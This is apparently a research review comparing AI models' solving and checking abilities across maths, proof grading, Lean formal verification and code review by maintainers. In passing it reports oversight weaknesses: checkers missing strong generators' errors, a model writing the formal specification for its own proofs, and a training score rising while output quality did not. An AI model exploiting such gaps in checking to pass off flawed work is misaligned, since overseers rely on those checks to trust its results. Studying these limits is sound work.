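Checking can also lag behind solving. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave only the new answer but still confirmed both the new and the old. The new training sentences did not say that the old answer was now wrong. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a milder version of this mistake with weekly music charts: they were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten.

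### Hard problems and strong generators

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve 4,444 problems and check the solutions. The problems came from 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model made 64 attempts at every problem, then judged a sample of every model's attempts, including its own. Where possible, half the attempts in each sample were right and half were wrong.

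Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. On easier problems, the checkers accepted more of the right answers but did not consistently catch more of the wrong ones. Case studies suggested that checkers rejected more right answers on hard problems because they often compared them with their own solutions, which tended to be wrong. A model that checks this way has to solve the problem first, so it benefits little from checking being easier in principle.

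The strength of the generator mattered most for catching errors. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak generator, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems that all of them had got wrong at least once, so differences between the problems don't explain the gap. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it to a wrong answer. The pattern also held for models that reason at length before they answer.

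A checker's error rates on a weak generator are therefore a poor guide to its error rates on a strong one, even when nobody has trained the generator to fool it. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time, and its checker accepts every right answer but catches only 17% of the wrong ones. Then 91.6% of the accepted answers are right, so checking raises accuracy by less than two percentage points. A model that gets better at solving must also get better at checking to keep catching the same share of its own mistakes.

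Models that solved more problems were generally better checkers. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the checker's own solving ability, but on hard maths problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, it levelled off at about 65%. Today's models are far stronger than any of the 15 tested, so 65% is not a ceiling for them. A more lasting result is that GPT-4o outperformed a 7-billion-parameter checker mainly when weak or middling generators worked on medium problems. It made little difference with strong generators or very hard problems.

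### Training one ability and testing the other

Developers can partly control which ability a model learns first by choosing which one to reward. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on 17,000 maths problems. They rewarded one copy for solving the problems. The other copy also solved problems, but they rewarded it only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Half of the solutions it practised judging were right and half were wrong, so always giving the same verdict would have been correct only half the time.

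They repeated this with models of three sizes. The table gives each model's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and its accuracy at judging a separate model's solutions.

| Model size (parameters) | Checking, before training | Checking, after training to solve | Checking, after training to check | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
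| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training to solve barely changed how well the smallest model checked work, and it made the middle-sized model worse at checking. Training to check made the models about as good at solving as training to solve did. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to check also used only about a quarter as many words and symbols per problem as the one trained to solve, possibly because it did less unnecessary rechecking.

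The paper concludes that learning to solve problems does not improve checking to the same degree, but its largest model is an exception. Training to solve raised that model's checking by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training to check. The solving results are also uneven. On AIME 2025, a hard math competition, the same model solved 18% of problems after training to solve and 12% after training to check. Finding out whether the asymmetry fades with size would require testing larger models.

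Both kinds of training relied on an answer key. Without one, a model can learn only from its own judgments, and it soon stops improving. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models had generated and accepted themselves, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models also settled on wrong answers to some questions and produced less varied attempts, which left the checker less to choose from.

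In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found a gap between solving and checking in creative writing too, although it has no answer key. They had small Qwen3 models write several stories and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2, as judge, preferred the chosen story to a single unselected one more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the model. They then trained a model on pairwise comparisons made by a frozen copy of itself, introducing new criteria one at a time. People preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Training against a fixed list of criteria worked much less well, because the score kept rising while the stories did not consistently improve.

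These results fit Wei's prediction that a good checker soon yields a good generator. Learning to Self-Verify found that, at least for small models doing maths, training a model to check answers was enough to make it better at solving problems, without using its verdicts to reward its solutions.

### Judging an answer and listing all the right ones

An automated checker often needs a set of tests or a list of acceptable answers, which somebody has to write. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested whether models that can judge answers can also write down the standard for judging them. In the simplest version, they showed a model 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The model either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that satisfied the rule.

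They scored both tasks with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model includes most of the right words and few wrong ones. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.77 at judging and 0.48 at listing. A 3-billion-parameter version scored 0.60 and 0.26, so the much larger model was better at both tasks but still far worse at listing than at judging. Part of the gap came from the answer format. When the researchers replaced free listing with a form that had a box for every word, the listing score of a 14-billion-parameter version rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below its judging score of 0.76.

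The models could state the rules correctly but had trouble producing the whole list in one pass. Even the smallest model scored 0.999 when asked to write the rule as a short program, which a computer then applied to the words. Giving GPT-5.1 time to reason raised its listing score from 0.67 to 0.98 and nearly closed its gap.

Software tests were harder to improve, because the model had to work out a program's correct output from a prose description. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.90 when it judged individual programs, but the test suites it wrote accepted only 42% of correct ones. In a closer look at the 14-billion-parameter model's suites, 70% ran properly but rejected a correct reference program because the model had got the expected results wrong. Reasoning raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8's suites from 0.65 to 0.86, still below the model's 0.96 for judging programs. It didn't help GPT-5.1.

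Running a correct program and copying its output into the tests as the expected results repaired many of the suites. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of usable suites rose from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still rejected about 95% of wrong programs. The model had been good at choosing what to test but had often computed the wrong expected results. However, the repair requires a correct program, which is often what the user wants the AI to write.

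Writing a standard is a kind of generation, and these models were worse at it than at applying a standard to one answer. Incomplete lists are also hard to correct. In one test, models reviewing answer lists spotted planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. A model may therefore judge individual answers well long before it can write a reliable answer key.

### Spending more computation on checking

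A model's checking score also depends on how much computation it gets. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of long tasks that an AI carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each pair had one successful attempt and one failed attempt.

An LLM judge normally reports the single score it considers most likely, so two attempts often tied even when the judge's probabilities favored the better one. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. With 20 possible scores, the judge chose the successful attempt 77.5% of the time, up from 73.1% with the coarsest scale. Averaging 16 checks instead of using one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Asking three separate questions, about whether the attempt met the requirements, produced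 the right output and avoided errors, raised accuracy to 78.3%, compared with about 76% for the best single question.

Repeating the check improved accuracy surprisingly little. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of just 15 checks, each 74.7% accurate, would have been right about 98% of the time. Most of the errors must therefore have recurred on the same pairs.

Better checking still improved the finished work. GPT-5.5 completed 83.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks on a single try. When it tried each task five times and Gemini chose among the attempts, the success rate rose to 86.5%. A perfect checker would have reached 92.1%, so Gemini achieved a bit more than a third of the possible improvement. Gemini is older and cheaper than GPT-5.5, the stronger model, so the result is encouraging for supervisors with limited means, but it doesn't measure the gap between solving and checking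 within either model.

### Why a positive gap does not settle the order

A model can check more accurately than it solves and still reach human level at solving first. West and colleagues' image tests come close to an example. Image-matching systems picked the picture that fitted a description more accurately than Midjourney, an image generator, produced fitting pictures. But the matching systems were less accurate than people, while Midjourney probably makes better pictures than most people can. The example is imperfect because different systems did the checking and the solving, and because West and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people would make worse pictures.

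A gap measured by filtering is even weaker evidence of human-level checking, because a checker barely better than a coin toss can produce one. Suppose a model is right half the time and accepts 60% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Its accepted answers are 54.5% right, which is a positive gap of 4.5 points. Its balanced accuracy is only 55%, which competent people would easily beat on most tasks.

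A model that scores equally well at solving and checking can still overtake experts at checking first. Suppose it gets 80% on both tasks. Experts solve 90% of the same problems but judge only 75% of solutions correctly, because they find other people's reasoning hard to follow. The model has then overtaken them at checking but not at solving.

Most of these experiments include no human scores. Researchers who add them should also have experts judge attempts from the strongest generators, because a checker that matches experts on a weak model's obvious errors may do much worse than they do on subtler ones.

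## How AI graders of mathematics compare with experts and proof checkers

AI can now prove theorems that every mathematician who tried had failed to prove. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In September OpenAI had announced a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

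AI has done better on these problems than the whole mathematical profession. Whether it can also check a proof as well as people can depends on the language the proof is written in. Most proofs mix prose with formulas, and a grader has to read them to judge them. A formal proof is written in a language so exact that an ordinary computer program can test each step.

### Grading proofs in prose

Mathematicians writing proofs in prose leave out steps that readers can supply themselves. The grader therefore has to decide whether each stated step is right and whether each gap is harmless.

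Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models as graders: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 families. The proofs were AI-written answers to problems at the level of the mathematical Olympiads, competitions for the strongest school-age mathematicians. Human experts had already graded every proof. The models received only the problem and the proof, and had to judge whether the proof was correct.

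Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The larger models' advantage lay almost entirely in catching errors. On average the small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the large ones, while their rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. (Naik and colleagues treat finding an error as the positive result, so what they call a "false negative" is a false acceptance.)

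Naik and colleagues noticed two kinds of error in models that accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty step and declared it valid. At other times it supplied a missing argument itself and approved the proof as if the argument had been there. Every reader of a prose proof has to fill in some omitted steps, but the second error takes this too far.

A model's measured accuracy as a grader can depend heavily on the wording of its prompt. A prompt requiring strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because the model began rejecting correct proofs, possibly because a step can look unjustified until a later part of the proof resolves the difficulty.

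Naik and colleagues then used an AI coding agent to search for better prompts. It found twelve that together let GPT-OSS-120B spot nearly all the errors in 140 flawed proofs. With the strictest single prompt, the model spotted 108. But with some of the twelve, it also rejected more than a third of correct proofs. The final version makes twelve calls to the same model. Five use a general grading prompt, and seven use specialized ones, such as one for checking whether each theorem's conditions hold. A proof is accepted if at least eight calls accept it.

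This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above that of the two large models. It also raised the share of proofs on which the model gave the same verdict three times in a row from 76.8% to 92.0%. Repeating the best single prompt twelve times did not work as well, because the same errors tended to recur, as they did in Kwok and colleagues' repeated checks.

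Even with different prompts, the calls' errors aren't independent. With all twelve calls, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of the flawed proofs in a collection of 1,000 and rejected 14% of the correct ones. If each call independently had a 30% chance of accepting a flawed proof, at least eight of the twelve would accept it less than 1% of the time.

Error rates like these are tolerable for grading a strong contestant but far too high for judging claims to have solved a famous problem. If 90% of the contestant's proofs are correct, fewer than 2% of those the checker accepts will be wrong. Maier points out that people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are mistaken. If one such claim in a hundred were correct, about 94% of those the same checker accepted would be wrong, even assuming, generously, that their errors were no harder to spot than those in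 Olympiad answers.

### Experts disagree too

Naik and colleagues used the experts' grades as the answer key, so their study can't show how well a single expert would have done. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure for competitions where graders only mark a proof right or wrong: people agree with one another about 90.4% of the time. That figure measures agreement rather than balanced accuracy, and it comes from different proofs, but it suggests that Gemini's 87.7% may not have been far below what one human grader achieves.

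Ospanov and colleagues' own experiment was harder for the models. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and added subtle errors, such as applying a lemma without justification. They chose the errors so that each solution would lose a particular number of points under the official type of marking scheme, where a perfect solution earns 7. Two people independently graded the 48 resulting solutions.

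They measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa, which is

κ = 1 − D / C.

D is the average squared difference between two graders' scores for the same solution. C is the average expected after shuffling one grader's scores at random among the solutions. Identical grades give a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For example, if D is 1 and C is 5, kappa is 0.8. Because the differences are squared, one three-point disagreement counts as much as nine one-point disagreements.

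The two experts' grades agreed with a kappa of 0.76. They gave exactly the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human grades that well. The models stayed below 0.70 when given a reference solution and the marking scheme. The best reached only 0.53 without them, since a model then has to work out what a correct solution needs before it can grade one.

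Ospanov and colleagues give the most detail on four models, all of which had the reference solution and marking scheme. When each model graded every solution 16 times and its most common grade was used, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.64, Gemini 3 Pro 0.45, Qwen3.5-27B 0.30 and Kimi K2.5 0.28. DeepSeek was a little too harsh, while the other three were too generous by an average of 1.4 to 2.2 points out of 7.

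Part of this weakness came from asking for a grade outright. Ospanov and colleagues instead had a model write a defence of every possible grade from 0 to 7. The model then acted as judge and scored the defences repeatedly, giving more attention to grades that looked promising or that it had rarely considered. This raised kappa to 0.63 for Gemini and 0.57 for Qwen, but the method needs a reference solution, which nobody has for a new theorem.

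The sample of 48 solutions to six problems is small, and the research team made all the solutions itself. The contrast with Naik and colleagues' results still makes sense, because a mostly correct solution with one planted flaw resembles the work of a strong generator, and Zhou and colleagues found that the errors checkers missed were those of strong generators. Choosing among eight grades is also harder than saying yes or no.

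### University mathematics

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses 272 problems at the advanced undergraduate and early graduate level, rather than competition problems. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven models then graded the same proofs on the same scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark.

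The table shows the results for three of the models. The study gives the false rejection rate only for DeepSeek-V3, which had the highest. The other two rates can be calculated from the pass rates.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed (false acceptance) | Sound proofs failed (false rejection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
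| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was within five percentage points of the experts', which makes it look better calibrated than it was. The rates were close partly because its two kinds of error offset each other. Of every 1,000 proofs, it passed about 128 that the experts had failed and failed about 83 that they had passed. GPT-5.2 Pro was the best judge overall, but its balanced accuracy works out to only about 77%.

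The judges were most generous in combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging finite objects, where the scores Llama 4 Maverick gave were on average 0.36 higher than the experts'. Several models also wrote their worst proofs there. Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs passed for every differential equations problem but only 27.3% of combinatorics problems. Leniency causes the most errors in subjects like this, where many of the proofs are bad. In complex analysis, some judges were harsher than the experts, who accepted proofs that left standard steps unstated.

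Gonzalez and colleagues tried to make GPT-5.2 Pro stricter by telling it to penalize proofs that relied on theorems beyond the level of the course. Its correlation with the experts hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. Prompts had a large effect in Naik and colleagues' study, but those prompts changed how the model read a proof, whereas Gonzalez and colleagues changed the standard it was supposed to apply.

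Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in automated reasoning has moved from generation to verification. Their results make this plausible, since experts passed 86.4% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, while the best judge caught fewer than two-thirds of the flawed proofs. But these figures measure different things on different scales. The experts also worked as a panel with a tie-breaker, and a single expert would presumably have missed some flaws too.

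### Ranking models and grading one proof

An automatic grader can look excellent at ranking models but poor at judging a particular proof. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built a grader called ProofAutoGrader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they gave a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. Its average grades for 14 models correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on 30 easier Olympiad-style problems and 0.93 on 30 harder ones. Over 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

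The same team also asked models to sort 1,000 individual proofs into four bands, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution. Each band held about a quarter of the proofs, so random guessing would have been right about 25% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 54.0% of the time.

Averaging explains much of the difference. If a grader's random error on a single proof is typically 2 points out of 7, its error on the average of 30 proofs is only about 0.4 points (2 divided by √30). A grader that gave every proof one extra point would still rank the models correctly and have a perfect correlation. ProofAutoGrader also had the reference solutions. A company can use such a tool to find out which of its models is improving, but an editor can't rely on it to judge a single submitted proof. Luong and colleagues recommend human verification of individual grades.

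Their data also let us compare how well the same models write and grade proofs. The second column below gives the share of available points that experts awarded each model's own proofs on the harder problems. The last column gives each model's average grading error as a share of the 7-point scale. The lowest achievable error was 3.9%.

| Model | Writing proofs | Grading: right band | Grading: average error |
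|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11.4% | 47.3% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | 44.3% | 30.2% |
| o3 | 20.5% | 54.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6% | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| Gemini Deep Think, gold-medal version | 65.7% | 50.2% | 18.4% |

The last model reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It earned more than three times as many points as o3 for writing proofs. When grading, it put fewer proofs in the right band than o3 did, although its errors were slightly smaller. Whatever improved its proof writing so much helped its grading much less. This is the most direct evidence that AI's ability to write prose proofs moved ahead of its ability to check them, though it comes from 2025 and the models have improved greatly since.

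Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, was accurate at checking final answers. When Luong and colleagues gave it the correct answer and asked whether a solution had reached it, the model accepted 517 of 525 right answers and rejected 274 of 275 wrong ones. But that task mostly requires recognizing when two answers are the same but written differently.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even, a person or AI system can write a = 2m and b = 2n, give m + n as the number whose double is a + b, and cite the distributive law to show that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean's kernel, a small core program, confirms that the law has that form and applies to those numbers, but it doesn't have to find m + n itself.

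The kernel checks each step of a longer proof the same way, accepting or rejecting it under a fixed set of rules, with no gaps to fill by guesswork. Lean also lists the assumptions a theorem depends on, so an author can't hide an unproved claim in the proof. Serious projects allow only three standard axioms.

Machines could check formal proofs decades before they could find important ones, because checking takes one pass through the steps, while finding a proof takes a long search. By the late 1970s, Automath, an early proof checker, could verify a whole textbook, but somebody first had to write out every step in its language, and that work kept formal proofs rare.

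Computer scientists were already debating the value of mechanical verification in 1979, as Kallel and El Louadi (2026) recount in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem because many of them read it, doubt it, simplify it and use it. They thought a long mechanical verification of a program could never earn the same trust because it is unreadable.

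### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without a paper, providing only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A person reading eight hours a day, at ten seconds a line, would need about 16 years to finish. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda, a checker independent of Lean's own kernel, checked the exported proof in under 28 minutes on the day of the release.

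The next day the maintainers of Lean and of Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four tests, taken from a list by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. The first was that the formal statement must really be the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. The second was that the files must compile, and dozens of people reported that they did. The third was that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's files must match Mathlib's statement, and two separate programs found them identical. For the fourth, several checkers written by different developers in different programming languages accepted every step, so a false proof could have passed only if they all had matching bugs.

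Sutherland and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein each ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had found the proof. Claude only helped to run the proof checkers, which produced the verdicts, so the AI was not marking its own work. Rubinstein published the scripts so that anybody could repeat the checks.

Mathematicians were much slower to understand the proof. On 22 November, Rubinstein (2026) posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page draft explanation written with the help of three AI systems. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and two other estimates, and reduces the inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. So the Lean community declared "full confidence" in a proof that nobody could yet explain from beginning to end. De Millo and his co-authors had good reason to doubt that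 this would happen, but it did because everyone understood the one sentence that the files had to prove.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Kallel and El Louadi therefore distinguish three layers in the claim that somebody has verified a theorem: whether every step is valid, which the kernel checks; whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking; and whether the result is new and important.

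A statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. Kallel and El Louadi take an example from Flyspeck, a project that formalized a proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof uses an upper limit of π/√18 + c/r on the fraction of a ball of radius r that the spheres can fill. The intended claim needed a single constant c for all packings, but the version in the project's blueprint allowed a different c for each packing. A proof checker would not have flagged either version.

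On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal model, each with a Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs total 20.6 megabytes, while the statements a person would have to read total 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statements are short but not easy to read, because they contain 218 definitions written for these results, including some for notions that Mathlib already defines. A result about lattices, for instance, comes with its own definitions of a Turing machine and of NP. A reader has to compare each new definition with the standard one.

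OpenAI did not record that an expert had read the formal statements. Its metadata describe the formal development as "agent-reviewed". According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the model that found the arguments also wrote the formal versions, so it wrote the specification for its own work. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that the metadata don't rule out that a person read the statements.

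One of the ten results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, the claim that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. Within a day, a critique that may itself have been machine-written claimed that the groups in the counterexample lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and other commentators found an apparent error in it. The dispute was still going four weeks later. As far as Kallel and El Louadi could find, no specialist had publicly read the 223-line statement and explained what it meant.

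The critique seems inconsistent with how Lean works. Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean's kernel has already checked that the groups have this property, and would have rejected any lemma that didn't apply to them. One of the other definitions could still be wrong, such as the statement's own version of a condition called property (T). A specialist could settle a doubt about a definition in days by reading it, without checking the proof.

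Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with an OpenAI result from May, a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a shortened version that they had verified themselves, and the field soon accepted it. Two cases can't establish much, since the problems come from different fields and operator algebras has fewer specialists. The Riemann proof is a useful third case. It was far longer than any of the August proofs and equally unread, but its statement came from Mathlib and the matter was settled in a day, which suggests that the statement is the obstacle.

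### Can AI check the statement?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can take over the second layer, even in principle. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question, the machine would need a formal version of the question. Somebody would then have to check that this version is faithful, and so on. The chain can end only when somebody judges, without proof, that a formal statement means what mathematicians mean.

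The argument shows that a proof checker can't judge whether a Lean statement matches the conjecture in a paper, but not that the final judge must be human. A language model can read both and say whether they match, as a specialist does, and its answer can be right or wrong.

Newer models have found mistakes that people had missed. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal that a team formalized by hand and reviewed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra then checked the work and found mistakes in the formal versions of 11 theorems. For another 7, they found that the journal papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team confirmed the findings and corrected the files, and nobody had reported a further mistake since the release.

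This is good evidence that AI can add to expert review of statements, but weaker evidence that AI is better than the experts, because nobody counted how many mistakes the experts had already caught or how many the models would have found alone. The team also doesn't say how many false alarms it had to discard. The errors were unintentional ones by human authors, and a model checking another model's statement might miss the same kinds of errors that the other model makes.

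Such audits are much needed. *Prove2Me* (2026) cites one in which only about 43% of the Lean statements with accepted proofs were faithful. According to the *Annals* team, a public collection of 3,604 formal conjectures had incorporated 511 corrections to faulty statements by October 2026. Many proofs also have no formal version. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's public mathematics repository had one.

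Kallel and El Louadi expect a growing backlog if people have to do all the auditing. In a given period, AI can produce B/g certified claims, where B is the budget and g is the cost per claim. Experts can audit H/a claims, where H is the number of hours they can spare and a is the number of hours each audit takes. OpenAI reported a computing cost of less than $2,000 per problem. At $2,000 each, $100,000 a month would pay for 50 claims. If the specialists in a small field could spare a total of 200 hours a month and each audit took 40 hours, they could audit five.

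Authors could shrink the backlog by using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist, which would help much more than shortening the files. AI could also shrink it by doing the first reading of each statement and leaving people the doubtful cases. The *Annals* results give some reason to think that audits will take less effort, although Kallel and El Louadi assume they won't.

### Which came first

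Automated checking of the steps in a formal proof came about half a century before AI learned to write such proofs. It also helped AI learn to write them, as one would expect from Wei's verifier's law. The comparison group hardly matters here, because no mathematician can match a proof checker's kernel at confirming millions of small steps.

AI seems to have learned to write prose proofs before it learned to grade them, but the two skills were measured against different groups. A gold medal at the Olympiad means matching the best school-age contestants, whereas the grading studies compare AI with trained mathematicians, a much higher standard. With a fairer comparison, the two skills might have arrived closer together. In the research results of 2026, AI surpassed professionals at doing mathematics. However, the strongest models named in the prose-grading studies, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini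 3.1 Pro, are well behind those that solved the open problems. Today's models may already grade Olympiad proofs as well as an expert. If so, they still reached that level after Gemini's gold medal in 2025, when the best grader in Luong and colleagues' test put barely half the proofs in the right band.

The order is least clear for checking whether a formal statement says what it is meant to say. AI was producing counterexamples to well-known conjectures by May 2026, and the first good sign that it could find mistakes in statements experts had approved came in October. The gap may be as short as a few months, or it may only reflect when somebody thought to run the test. A mathematician who wants to rely on an AI's formal proof today needs a trustworthy reading of only perhaps a few hundred lines out of a million.

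## How tests and AI reviewers of software compare with maintainers

Most software has no equivalent of Lean's kernel. Programmers can prove that a program is correct, but someone first has to state exactly what it should do, and few projects do this. Most rely instead on four weaker checks, which can disagree about the same code.

The library program from earlier passes its tests even though it wrongly charges for days when the library is closed. Someone who reads the code may notice that mistake. Someone looking for security flaws checks whether an outsider could abuse the program, perhaps to see what other people have borrowed. The maintainers decide whether the program belongs in their project. They might reject even a program that computes every fine correctly if it adds a second calendar to a project that already has one.

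### Where AI coding stands in late 2026

AI can now outperform experts at writing code when success is easy to measure. FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from Berkeley, deletes the main contribution from the code behind 48 published computer science papers and gives an AI agent five hours to write something better. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the researchers' code on 28. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) found that AI can rebuild entire programs without seeing the original source code.

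AI also speeds up ordinary development. The research group Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of the days people worked on it, a single contributor's output that day would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Three AI models estimated these times, so the figures are rough.

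### Would the maintainers merge it?

In March 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported how often maintainers would accept AI-written changes that had passed automated tests. The changes were solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. The benchmark gives a model a project's code and a description of what is wrong with it, then runs hidden tests on the model's solution.

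METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the tests. The AI-written changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written any of the changes.

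The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, all of which their own projects had previously approved, so a single maintainer's verdict is an unreliable standard for judging a change. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 68%. A model with a 34% merge rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. This adjustment assumes that maintainers are as inconsistent about AI-written changes as about human-written ones.

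After the adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the test scores, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Some of these changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to check. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem, so they were false acceptances by any standard. The mix of problems varied between models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Claude models.

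METR also converted the scores into a time horizon, the time a person would need for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes using the tests' scores but only about 8 minutes using the maintainers', as The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports. These estimates are less stable than the merge rates because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length.

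The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had one attempt, without the chance to revise after feedback that human contributors usually get. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Unlike in a normal review, the maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI.

The difference between the two scores seemed to grow by 9.6 points a year, but this estimate depends on which models are included. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

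### Later evidence on merging

The closest thing to a replication with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers wrote the criteria a change would have to meet before they would merge it. Programs and AI judges then apply those criteria, so no maintainer looks at the AI's work.

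One task asks for a new function that prints warnings, adding the label "warning:" and sending the message to the right place. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest to the same place directly. The output was correct, but if somebody later changed where the function sends its messages, the first line would go to the new place and the rest to the old one. This failed a criterion, which was enough to block the change.

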